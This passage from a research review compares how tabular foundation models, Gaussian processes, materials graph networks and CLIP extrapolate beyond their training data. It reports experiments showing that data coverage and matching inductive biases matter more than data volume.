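The second split extrapolates mainly in the output. On the GSM8K tasks, 96.2% of the withheld answers were larger than every training answer, but in 82.3% of the withheld rows each of the problem's quantities stayed inside its own training range. Suppose the rule is a × b, both inputs run from 1 to 10, and we withhold the 19 pairs whose product exceeds 50. The withheld pair 9 × 9 is in range on both inputs because the training rows include 10 × 1 and 1 × 10, but no training row has both inputs above 7. The training data therefore lacks some combinations of inputs, which is milder extrapolation than moving every input out of range.

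Cheng and colleagues scored each method by R², which measures how closely the predictions follow the answers, and by rounded accuracy, which is the share of predictions that equal the right answer after rounding to a whole number. The two scores can differ widely. If the answers have a standard deviation of 100 and a model is always too high by exactly 1, its R² is 0.9999 and its rounded accuracy is 0%.

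The table gives results on the GSM8K tasks with 128 rows. TabM is a neural network method, and xRFM is a kernel method that learns which features matter. PySR performs symbolic regression, searching for a formula that fits the data. Its formulas here could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, rounding down and absolute value. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, received the rows as text in its prompt.

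| Method | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, largest answers withheld | Median R², largest answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabM | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| xRFM | 7.0% | 0.4% | −2.99 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |

TabPFN and the quadratic polynomial have nearly the same accuracy on the random split, where the test data resemble the training data. When the largest answers are missing from training, the polynomial is almost five times as accurate, a difference that can't be seen in the random-split results.

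TabPFN was the only one of the nine tabular machine-learning methods with a positive median R² in the withheld region, so its predictions there usually followed the trend. However, on 70 of the 100 tasks it got no withheld answer right. XGBoost could not follow the trend because a tree-based model of this kind cannot predict a value above the largest one in its training data.

#### Sixteen times as many rows

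Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 to 2,048 rows. The extra rows came from the same tasks and the same split, so they included none of the largest answers.

| Split | Number of rows | TabPFN v2.5 | TabM | xRFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 | 16.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Random | 128 | 39.5% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Random | 2,048 | 62.0% | 31.6% | 36.8% |
| Largest answers withheld | 32 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
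| Largest answers withheld | 128 | 7.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Largest answers withheld | 2,048 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 1.8% |

Going from 128 to 2,048 rows raised TabPFN's accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on the random split and by 0.4 points (95% interval −3.4 to 3.9) on the largest answers. Its best result on the largest answers was 10.5%, at 512 rows. The xRFM figures are corrected for a scoring error that had put its accuracy on the random split with 2,048 rows at 1.7% instead of 36.8%. The correction barely changed its accuracy on the largest answers.

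The R² results were more mixed. Between 128 and 2,048 rows, TabM's median R² on the largest answers rose from −1.18 to 0.46, and its typical error halved. Six other methods also improved, but their R² stayed negative, so they still did worse than a constant equal to the average of the withheld answers. TabPFN v2.5's R² fell from 0.76 to 0.28. More rows can therefore improve rough predictions above the training outputs, probably because most of the test inputs were in range and the extra rows filled in the space around them. The claim that data volume hardly matters holds here for exact answers, but not for the approximate accuracy of every method.

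#### Whose building blocks match the rule?

Cheng and colleagues also sorted the GSM8K tasks by the simplest type of formula that reproduces their rows. Rational formulas are quadratic polynomials that can also use the reciprocal of each input. The "other" tasks include rules with conditions, whole-number steps or repeated calculations. The entries are accuracies on the withheld largest answers, again with 128 rows.

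| Method | Linear (14 tasks) | Multiplicative (11) | Quadratic (19) | Rational (7) | Other (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 33.5% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Linear regression on logarithms | 28.3% | 100% | 2.0% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| Quadratic polynomial | 100% | 9.1% | 100% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| PySR | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 100% | 58.2% |

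The simple regressions score 100% almost by construction, since a task counts as linear only if linear regression reproduces it. The rest of the table is more informative. Without any new data, linear regression goes from perfect to useless when the rule changes from a sum to a product, and taking logarithms first reverses the result.

The main weakness of the design is that PySR builds formulas from the operations of school arithmetic, which are also the operations the GSM8K problems use. On the competition problems, where the rules are more complicated, PySR got 15.7% of the largest answers right, compared with 10.4% for repeating the largest training answer. One of these tasks asks how long a walk takes at a new speed. Its exact formula contains a square root, which PySR did not have, and PySR answered only 3.8% of the withheld questions correctly. A quadratic polynomial that could also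 use reciprocals answered 76.9% correctly, because the inputs took so few distinct values that it could imitate the square root. Even on GSM8K, 23 of the 49 "other" tasks were not fully solved by any formula-based method. The experiment therefore shows that a matching assumption helps far more than extra rows, but not that searching for formulas is a good general way to extrapolate.

The comparison is also limited because the methods had the same rows but different inputs. The formula-based methods received only the quantities in each problem, whereas TabPFN and the other tabular methods also received derived columns, such as logarithms and remainders, for an average of about 45 columns. Some of PySR's advantage may therefore come from having fewer irrelevant columns to consider. Cheng and colleagues also ran PySR only with 128 rows, so their results don't show whether more data would have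 helped it find the remaining formulas.

GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently from the other models. It was scored on only 87 of the 100 tasks, because the prompts for the other 13 were too long for it. On 32 tasks it got every withheld answer right, and on 49 it got none, so it seems either to find the rule or not. It scored 39.2% on the largest answers, against 8.9% for TabPFN on the same 87 tasks, though the two were close on the random split. The language model's advantage presumably comes from what it learned in pretraining. The prompt also included an identifier such as "gsm8k-000007", which might have helped it recognise a published problem, although the numbers in the tables were new. Far stronger language models now exist, so its score is a poor guide to what language models in general can do.

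### Physical laws outside the sampled range

Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, tested models on inputs outside the training range. They generated tables from 316 physical equations and drew the training points from a box that gave each input a fixed range. They drew the out-of-domain test points from a wider box and discarded any that fell inside the original one. For example, an input that ran from 0 to 10 in training could run from −5 to 15 in testing. They used 50, 200 or 2,000 training points, with noise of 0%, 1% or 10%.

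The experiments compared four pretrained models for tables with six baselines trained from scratch on each task. Two of the pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, were trained only on synthetic tables. TabDPT was trained only on real ones, and Real-TabPFN-2.5 on both. None of the four had been trained on a physical law with a numerical output. The baselines included a GP with a squared-exponential kernel and a noise term.

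TabPFN-3 ranked first overall, both inside and outside the box. But outside the box the methods moved closer together and the ranking changed more than in any other comparison, which Tenachi and colleagues describe as convergence on a common failure. With 2,000 points, the GP was the best baseline outside the box. Its average rank, out of 26 combinations of method and settings, was 9.85 after tuning, against 8.47 for TabPFN-3. A GP returns to its prior mean away from the data, but the shell starts at the edge of the data and extends only half a box-width beyond it. A smooth kernel can often predict well at that distance when the true function is smooth. Ranks compare methods with one another, so these results can't show how much using 2,000 points instead of 50 reduced the error outside the box.

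#### The oscillator that every model loses

Tenachi and colleagues showed the failure directly in a simpler experiment on a damped oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring as friction slows it down. They gave each model 200 noiseless measurements between times 0 and 2, then had it predict the motion up to time 6.

All four pretrained models reproduced the oscillation inside the measured interval and flattened to a constant within about half a cycle after it. TabDPT continued the oscillation longest, for about a quarter of a cycle before it began to flatten. CatBoost, a tree-based method, repeated the last measured value. The GP also relaxed to a constant, even though its error bars inside the interval were almost zero, so an excellent fit to the measured data did not help it extrapolate.

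TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 both levelled off at a constant close to zero, where the true oscillation eventually ends up. TabICLv2's predicted probabilities also formed wave-like bands beyond the data. To check whether the bands followed the real motion, Tenachi and colleagues slid the true curve along the time axis in 201 steps and measured how well each position matched the predictions. The correct position ranked 98th for TabICLv2 and 157th for TabPFN-3, so neither model had recovered the timing of the oscillation.

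The data contained more than enough information to continue the curve. When a damped oscillator is measured at equal time steps, each value is a fixed combination of the previous two:

xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ − b·xₖ₋₁

Four exact measurements give two equations for a and b, and a and b then determine every later measurement. Someone who assumed this rule could predict the motion at time 6 from only 4 of the 200 points. None of the models tested has this rule built in, and adding more points between times 0 and 2 would not supply it.

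#### Units and noise

Physicists can also assume that the units of an equation must balance. For small swings, the period of a pendulum depends on its length L and on gravity g, and the only combination of the two with units of time is C√(L/g), where C is a plain number. One measurement gives C, and therefore the period of a pendulum of any length. Tenachi and colleagues looked for signs that the models benefited from such constraints. They counted the independent unit-free combinations that each equation's inputs can form, but found that the errors were related to the number of columns rather than to this count. This is unsurprising, since the models receive numbers without units. TabPFN-3 had its largest lead on the 26 equations whose form units determine completely, but these are all simple products of powers, which are probably easier for other reasons.

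The prior also affects predictions inside the training domain. Most of the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN contain noise in every variable. On noiseless physical data, an 80% prediction interval from one of the TabPFN models contained nearly 100% of the true values once there were 200 training points, because the intervals shrank more slowly than the errors. With 10% noise, the intervals were about right. TabICLv2 also trained on noisy synthetic tables, but its intervals were only slightly too wide, so the noise in the prior cannot be the whole explanation.

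### TabPFN against Gaussian processes

Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFN with a GP on simple functions. They gave both methods 11 or 31 noisy points between −1 and 1 and had them predict the function from −4.5 to 4.5. They selected the GP's kernel from five candidates by maximising the marginal likelihood. The two methods produced similar curves between the data points. Beyond the points, TabPFN v2's predictions stayed at roughly the last observed level, whereas the GP's quickly returned to zero, its prior mean.

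The better behaviour depends on the function. Staying at the last level is correct for a step function that is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Both behaviours are wrong for the line y = x, which a GP with a linear kernel would have continued.

TabPFN's wider error bars were more useful than the GP's. For the curve x², TabPFN's 95% intervals outside the data contained the true values 43% of the time with 11 points and 68% with 31, while the GP's contained them 4% and 8% of the time. Here more data in the same region did help, by making TabPFN less confident. Its average interval outside the data widened from 8.5 to 11.9 units, but 68% coverage is still far short of 95%.

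Other comparisons test predictions inside the training domain, where a poor kernel can also reduce accuracy. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, gave TabPFN v2.5 and a GP the same samples from standard test functions. They left the GP at its default settings, with a squared-exponential kernel. The table shows the typical error, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the outputs, for functions of ten inputs with very little noise.

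| Function | GP, 100 points | TabPFN, 100 points | GP, 400 points | TabPFN, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Wing Weight | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Dixon–Price | 0.442 | 0.427 | 0.279 | 0.162 |
| Rosenbrock | 0.459 | 0.379 | 0.337 | 0.105 |

On the Griewank function, a smooth bowl with small ripples, the GP with 100 points was about nine times as accurate as TabPFN with 400. On the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, four times as many points cut TabPFN's error by almost three quarters but the GP's by only about a quarter. Johnson and colleagues then replaced the squared-exponential kernel with the power exponential, which has the same form but fits the exponent on the distance instead of fixing it at 2. The GP improved markedly on both Rosenbrock and Dixon–Price. They made this change after the default kernel did badly, and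 TabPFN users have no kernel to choose. Still, a GP with a well-matched kernel can clearly beat TabPFN by a wide margin, and a GP with a poor one may gain little from extra data.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, also found that the better model depends on the function. With two inputs and 300 points, the GP was more accurate on a smooth bowl and TabPFN v2 was more accurate on a bowl covered in regular ripples. Neither had a general advantage across 87 comparisons on a standard set of 29 varied functions with 10, 30 and 100 inputs. The GP had a significantly lower error in 40 comparisons, TabPFN in 37, and 10 were ties. TabPFN ranked the points better in 52 comparisons and the GP did in 33.

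### Changing the synthetic tables

If the synthetic tables supply the inductive bias, changing them should change how a PFN extrapolates. Successive versions of TabPFN give some evidence of this. In the TabularMath experiment, version 2 had a median R² of −1.34 on the largest answers, not far from the −1.67 that Cheng and colleagues got by always predicting the largest training answer. This fits the flat extrapolation that Zhang and colleagues saw. Version 2.5 reached 0.76 on the same rows. The two versions differ in architecture as well as in their synthetic tables, so the tables may not be the only reason for the improvement.

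*TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on a later version of TabPFN, lists a new architecture and improved synthetic training tables among the changes. TabPFN-3 is still one of the models that could not continue the damped oscillator.

Prior Labs trained the next version, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), on more synthetic tables with grouped data, in which the test rows come from a group that is absent from training. The new model improved on TabPFN-3 on a benchmark of real tables with such splits, for example between one set of hospitals and another. It matched the best competing methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, but carefully tuned neural networks remained ahead when the benchmark included larger tables. Prior Labs also doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes each cell, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new synthetic tables.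 None of the known-rule experiments described here tested this version.

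## Tests on real materials and images

With real data, researchers often don't know in advance whether the group they withhold lies outside the training domain. Suppose a chemist trains a model on all the compounds in a database except those containing magnesium, then tests it on the magnesium compounds. These may closely resemble compounds of other metals in the training set, in which case the test only measures interpolation.

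### Leaving out parts of the periodic table

Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 tests of this kind in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (preprint 2024, published in *Communications Materials* in 2025). Their models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy a compound releases or absorbs when it forms from its pure elements, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. The data came from three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million).

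In each test, Li and colleagues withheld one group of materials and trained models on the rest. A group was all materials containing a given element, all materials containing any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a given symmetry. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 materials. They compared five models, listed here with their average errors on a random fifth of the Materials Project.

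| Model | What it receives | Error (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN, a graph neural network | Atoms, bonds and the angles between bonds | 0.033 |
| GMP, a neural network | Features of the electron density | 0.052 |
| LLM-Prop, a language model | A text description of the crystal | 0.063 |
| XGBoost | 273 calculated chemical and structural descriptors | 0.078 |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | The same 273 descriptors | 0.090 |

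The models did well on most of the tests meant to be hard. In the preprint, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that withheld one element from the Materials Project, and XGBoost did so on 68%, though neither had any examples of how the missing element bonds with others. When Li and colleagues withheld a whole row of the periodic table, ALIGNN's R² was still between 0.95 and 0.97 for the fourth, fifth and sixth rows, probably because the rows above and below are similar.

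Generalising to a symmetry class left out of training was easier still. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every held-out space group, the finest of the three symmetry classifications. A slight distortion changes a cubic crystal's symmetry class while barely moving its atoms, so a training set with no cubic crystals still contains near-copies of them.

Good transfer did not require a large database either. Li and colleagues took about 1,200 structures made only from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, and withheld one metal at a time. XGBoost's R² ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

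The main exceptions were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN's R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. The model systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so it could still help to rank candidate materials. To find the source of the errors, Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first and measured which inputs drove the corrections. Chemical composition mattered much more than crystal structure, which suggests that the relationship between chemistry and energy is different for these elements.

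### Which withheld materials are really new?

To find out whether a withheld group lay outside the training domain, Li and colleagues looked at how the training data cover the space in which a model represents materials. Their test has four steps:

1. Train the model without the group, then collect its internal representation of every material. For the tree-based models, use the descriptors instead.
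2. Reduce these representations to points on a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Put a small bell curve on each training point and combine them into a density.
4. Count a test material as in-domain if the density at its position is above 0.001.

| Withheld group | Database | Share of test materials in-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium compounds | JARVIS | 76% |
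| Oxygen compounds | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen compounds | OQMD | 13% |
| Compounds with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Compounds with any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |

The density test also separated good predictions from bad ones within a group of compounds. For oxygen compounds, R² was close to 0 for the 87% that were out-of-domain, but above 0.9 for some of the others. The 13% of hydrogen compounds that were in-domain had an R² of 0.8. So whether a compound contains oxygen is a poor guide to where predictions fail, even though oxygen compounds are one of the hardest groups to predict.

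These percentages are rough for several reasons. A plane can't preserve all the distances in a high-dimensional space, so a material may look well covered in the projection when it isn't. The percentages also depend on the chosen threshold of 0.001. Density tracked prediction error only on average, with many exceptions for individual materials. The neural networks' representations also come from training on formation energies. A network that wrongly treats a new element like a familiar one could place that element's compounds among the training data, and the test would then count them as in-domain.

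Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, avoided the projection by measuring distances in the original representation space. For each element, they sorted the compounds containing it by the fraction of atoms that were that element. Compounds with a higher fraction lay further from those without the element, and predictions for them were generally worse. At low fractions, most models did nearly as well as on a random split. This pattern held in all three databases. A test on magnesium compounds therefore mixes materials close to the training data with materials far from it.

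### When more data increases the error

Li and colleagues used the density test to examine the common argument that larger training sets will eventually let models generalise to new kinds of material. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), which introduced the GNoME models, reports that test error falls as a power law as training data grows and that out-of-distribution generalisation emerges with scale. According to Li and colleagues, part of the evidence for this generalisation was good performance on structures with five or more elements, which were left out of the training data.

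Their own experiments suggest that this was interpolation. They found that 92% of such structures were in-domain and that ALIGNN's error on them fell steadily with more data, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" implies. The error was also lower than on the ordinary test set. The GNoME work also reports improvement with scale on crystals from random searches, which often have unusually high energies. The five-element result does not show whether those crystals were out-of-domain.

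For groups that were mostly out-of-domain, adding training data sometimes increased the error. Li and colleagues trained ALIGNN on random samples of the structures without fluorine and tested it on those with fluorine. Increasing the sample from 100 to 100,000 structures made an already large error larger. For hydrogen compounds in the Materials Project, the error fell at first and then rose. In OQMD, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set went from 10,000 to a million structures. Over the same range, the error on structures without hydrogen kept falling, so the network had not run out of capacity.

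In the OQMD experiment, a network trained on 1% of the structures without hydrogen made errors centred on zero with a fairly narrow spread. With more data, the errors spread out and shifted towards overestimates. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training domain and leave its cause to future work. Extra data made the predictions worse here, whereas extra rows barely changed TabPFN's out-of-domain accuracy on school-maths tables.

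The size of the effect may depend on how Li and colleagues tuned their models. They tuned each model once, on a random validation sample from the whole database, and reused the settings for every test because tuning separately for more than 700 tests would have taken too much computation. But XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds of training before it began to rise, so stopping at that point would have given a lower error. The experiment shows that scaling a model tuned for in-domain accuracy can make it less accurate out-of-domain, but it doesn't show that every model must get worse.

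### What a model assumes about an unseen element

LLM-Prop, the language model, performed worst of the five models in most of the tests that withheld an element, although it did well on random splits and on withheld symmetry classes. Li and colleagues suggest that it lacked an inductive bias that the others had. ALIGNN and the tree-based models describe an element by properties such as its row, column and electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons), so they can place bromine between chlorine and iodine without having seen it. LLM-Prop receives the symbol for bromine as text, with no built-in relation to the other two elements.

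This comparison can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, ran the cleaner experiment. They kept the ALIGNN architecture and the training data fixed and changed only the list of numbers that stands for each element:

- Fixed-zero gives every element the same list of zeros, so the network sees only the geometry of the crystal.
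- One-hot gives each element its own slot, which contains 1 for that element and 0 for all others.
- Four other encodings use the atomic number, the atomic number with row and column, a set of properties sorted into bins, or nine numerical properties.

The table shows the average error, in eV per atom, on compounds of an element that was absent from training. For the fluorine test, chlorine and bromine were also absent from training.

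| Withheld element | Fixed-zero | One-hot | Worst of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Iodine | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Boron | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Hydrogen | 2.64 | 2.76 | 1.88 |
| Oxygen | 0.92 | 2.83 | 0.75 |
| Fluorine | 1.05 | 2.83 | 1.20 |

One-hot encoding did worse than giving the network no information about elements in five of the six tests. The slot for the withheld element is 0 in every training example, so the network can't learn how to use it from the data. At test time the slot becomes nonzero and adds an essentially arbitrary signal. This is the same problem as the input that never varied in the linear kernel example, and training on more compounds of other elements would not fix it. All four encodings that relate elements to one another beat one-hot in every test. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance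 in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, likewise found that physical encodings improve on one-hot out-of-distribution, especially with small training sets.

Adding chemical detail did not reliably help. The encoding based on nine numerical properties worked well for iodine but was the worst of the four encodings for hydrogen. When Zhao and Li reassigned the lists of numbers among the elements, leaving each list intact, the errors changed. The errors therefore depend on which elements the encoding makes similar, not just on the size or format of the list.

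They then designed an encoding from a network of similarities between elements, using chemical properties and positions in the periodic table but no formation energies. It had a lower error than the binned properties on all six elements and avoided the large hydrogen error of the nine numerical properties. Although this better inductive bias reduced the error, the worst result, on the fluorine test, was still about 0.95 eV per atom, far above the 0.033 that Li and colleagues got from ALIGNN on a random split.

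### A few relevant examples

Zhao and Li next moved a few compounds of the withheld element from the test set to the training set. With the binned encoding, adding two compounds cut the errors for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%. Adding ten brought the error below 0.2 eV per atom for all six elements. For hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine, adding ten gave between 85% and 95% of the improvement from adding a thousand.

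Adding hundreds of thousands of structures without hydrogen made predictions for hydrogen compounds worse, while adding just two structures with hydrogen, in the hydrogen learning curve, made them much better. This is the clearest contrast in the materials data between the coverage and the volume of training data. The two experiments used different databases and settings, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared exactly.

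The encoding also mattered much less once there was some coverage. Zhao and Li measured the gap between the best and worst of three encodings (one-hot, binned properties and numerical properties).

| Element | Gap with no examples (eV/atom) | Gap with ten examples (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 1.25 | 0.065 |
| Oxygen | 2.50 | 0.046 |
| Fluorine | 1.82 | 0.096 |

The same trend appeared with CGCNN, an older graph network. So the choice of inductive bias had a very large effect where there were no data and a small one where there were ten examples.

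Retraining on the ten compounds taught the network something about how hydrogen behaves in compounds, beyond correcting the systematic overestimates that Li and colleagues had found. For comparison, Zhao and Li used the same compounds to fit a straight-line correction to the original predictions, without retraining the network. This correction reduced the hydrogen error from 1.62 to 0.59, whereas retraining reduced it to 0.135.

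#### Which of the old data matter?

Xiao and Tadano asked which compounds of other elements help most when the target element is missing from the training data. They froze a graph network pretrained on a large collection of crystals and fitted simpler models to its representations. For each element, they traced how the average representation moved as the element's share of the atoms rose from about 10% to 90%, and summarised this movement as a direction. They counted two elements as similar if their directions nearly matched. For copper, the six closest were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium. Computing this ranking requires no measurements of the property to be predicted.

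They then removed the compounds of the six closest elements from the training pool, and compared the result with removing those of the elements ranked 11th to 16th. Every model trained on 10,000 compounds. The test compounds had more than 40% of their atoms from the withheld element. Besides formation energy, the models predicted the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. The table gives the increase in average error on OQMD, in thousandths of an eV (per atom for formation energy). The ranges cover three types of fitted model.

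| Representation | Property | Six closest elements removed | Six lower-ranked elements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained graph network | Formation energy | 100–110 | under 5 |
| Pretrained graph network | Band gap | 42–85 | under 2 |
| Calculated descriptors | Formation energy | 55–100 | under 7 |
| Calculated descriptors | Band gap | 46–53 | under 2 |

For the calculated descriptors, Xiao and Tadano instead ranked elements by the similarity of their properties. For the pretrained network, the network's own directions identified useful compounds better than either that ranking or the columns of the periodic table. The same 10,000 compounds can cover a new element well or poorly, depending on how the model represents them. Inductive bias therefore affects coverage, and counting which elements appear in a dataset is not enough to measure it.

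The network had learned about each withheld element during pretraining, so the element was new only to the simpler model fitted on top. The calculated descriptors, which do not have this complication, gave the same pattern.

Such measures can help data collectors choose what to add. In 2023, Li, DeCost and colleagues studied models that had been trained on one version of a materials database and then had to predict newer entries. Adding only 1% of the new entries to the training data greatly improved accuracy when the team selected them with UMAP or chose those on which several models disagreed.

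### Attempts to extrapolate further

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, tried to improve extrapolation without new examples from the target region. They used three graph networks already trained on the Open Catalyst dataset, which describes molecules on surfaces, and kept the networks' weights fixed. They then trained a simple regression model to predict formation energy from the three networks' combined features. They compared this approach with CGCNN, adjusting all of its weights.

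The first benchmark had 9,024 layered crystals, made from 188 host structures with other atoms inserted between the layers, as in some batteries. In the second, models were trained on alloys from the 2018 Materials Project and tested on alloys added by 2021, some with energies far above the 2018 maximum of 1.575 eV per atom. The table gives the root mean squared error in eV per atom.

| Test | Fixed networks and simple regression | CGCNN trained throughout |
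|---|---|---|
| Layered crystals, random split | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| New host structures | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| New hosts and energies outside the range | 0.199 | 0.308 |
| 2021 alloys, energies within the 2018 range | 0.151 | 0.332 |
| 2021 alloys, energies above the 2018 range | 0.881 | 2.778 |

The improvement is largest for the alloys with the highest energies, although 0.881 is still nearly six times the error on the other alloys. Sugiura and Mizoguchi argue that training a whole network on one property keeps its outputs near the range of the training data, while a simple regression can continue a trend beyond it. That can't be the whole explanation, because CGCNN's error was also more than twice as large on the 2021 alloys within the range. The new method also combined three networks, while CGCNN used one. When the same kind of simple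 regression used calculated descriptors instead of pretrained features, its error above the range was 2.262, so most of the gain depended on the pretrained features.

Those features came from large amounts of data outside the task, and the failures show the limits of such data. The method did badly on hosts made of yttrium and oxygen, although yttrium was present in the Open Catalyst data. It was rare among the layered crystals. Predictions were good for lithium, which was absent from the Open Catalyst data but common among the layered crystals. Graphite hosts also had large errors, even though both datasets contained plenty of carbon, because graphite's electrons behave unlike those of the other hosts.

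Another approach uses a language model to supply assumptions. *MOTIF* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to sort materials into families, and keeps only the groupings that help on simulated out-of-distribution tests built from the training data. The researchers tested the method by predicting band gaps for layered perovskites, a type of crystal, with unfamiliar organic molecules between the layers. This grouping was the only one of several uses of language models they tried that consistently beat a strong baseline. It outperformed groupings by experts, but was only competitive with the best standard methods for selecting input features.

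### Photographs, sketches and CLIP

CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. Earlier classifiers had mostly trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, nearly all photographs. They lost much of their accuracy on sketches or paintings of the same objects, while CLIP lost far less.

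Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why. They measured effective robustness, a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy expected of ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score. The subtraction is needed because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted tests too.

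They considered five explanations:

- **The number of images.** Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.
- **Learning from captions.** Fang and colleagues found the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels. The two were about equally robust.
- **The wording of the text at test time.** More than a hundred variations gave no real gain.
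- **The loss function.** Networks that trained on ImageNet with similar losses showed little or no effective robustness.
- **The mix of images.** Training on 15 million varied pictures from the photo site Flickr made models more robust than ImageNet training did, even when the method made almost no use of language.

Only the mix of images made a large difference. This supports the view that the coverage of the training data matters more than its volume, but it fits poorly with the claim that inductive bias matters most, because changing the loss and the form of supervision had little effect. OpenAI's researchers had also found that architecture and model size did not affect CLIP's robustness. These alternatives may all have shared much the same assumptions about images, whereas the element encodings differed greatly in what they treated as similar. Still, the image studies include no example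 of a change in inductive bias that compensated for missing coverage.

#### Removing images that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP did well on sketches because its training data contained nearly identical sketches. They removed duplicates from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they then deleted every image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet image was, which removed 8.3 million images in total.

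A CLIP model trained without near-copies of the test images got 44.8% of the sketches right, against 50.2% for one trained with them. ImageNet models with similar accuracy on photographs would be expected to get about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and that the scale and diversity of its training data explain more.

The same experiments also showed that the number of training images is a poor predictor of accuracy. Discarding the half of the dataset least like the test set largely preserved accuracy, but discarding the most similar images quickly reduced it. Training on a selected set of 100 million images gave roughly the same performance as training on the full 200 million.

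But deleting the sketches closest to the test sketches leaves other sketches in the training data. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the model can still learn what a line drawing looks like from sketches of cats and furniture. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images remained after a version of the earlier clean-up that covered six test sets. They call such images renditions, to distinguish them from natural images, which keep the fine textures of a photograph.

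#### Removing the whole style

The 2024 study used thousands of hand-labelled images to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions. This produced one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. The study then trained CLIP models on datasets of the same size with different mixtures of the two, and removed wrongly sorted images from the test sets. The table gives the average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

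| Training images (about 57 million in each case) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one percentage point. The number of images was the same, so the gain came from covering renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared natural-only training sets with randomly selected sets of the same size, from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as the others on most rendition tests.

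Natural images still helped models recognise renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. For the hydrogen compounds, by contrast, more data from elsewhere increased the error. Photographs and drawings of a dog share an outline, so some of what a network learns from one applies to the other. However, adding renditions raised accuracy on renditions much more efficiently than adding natural images did. The 17.8% may also be slightly too high, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues set their classifiers to 98% precision, and 2% of 57 million is more than a million images that may not be natural.

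## Experiments on assumptions learned in pretraining

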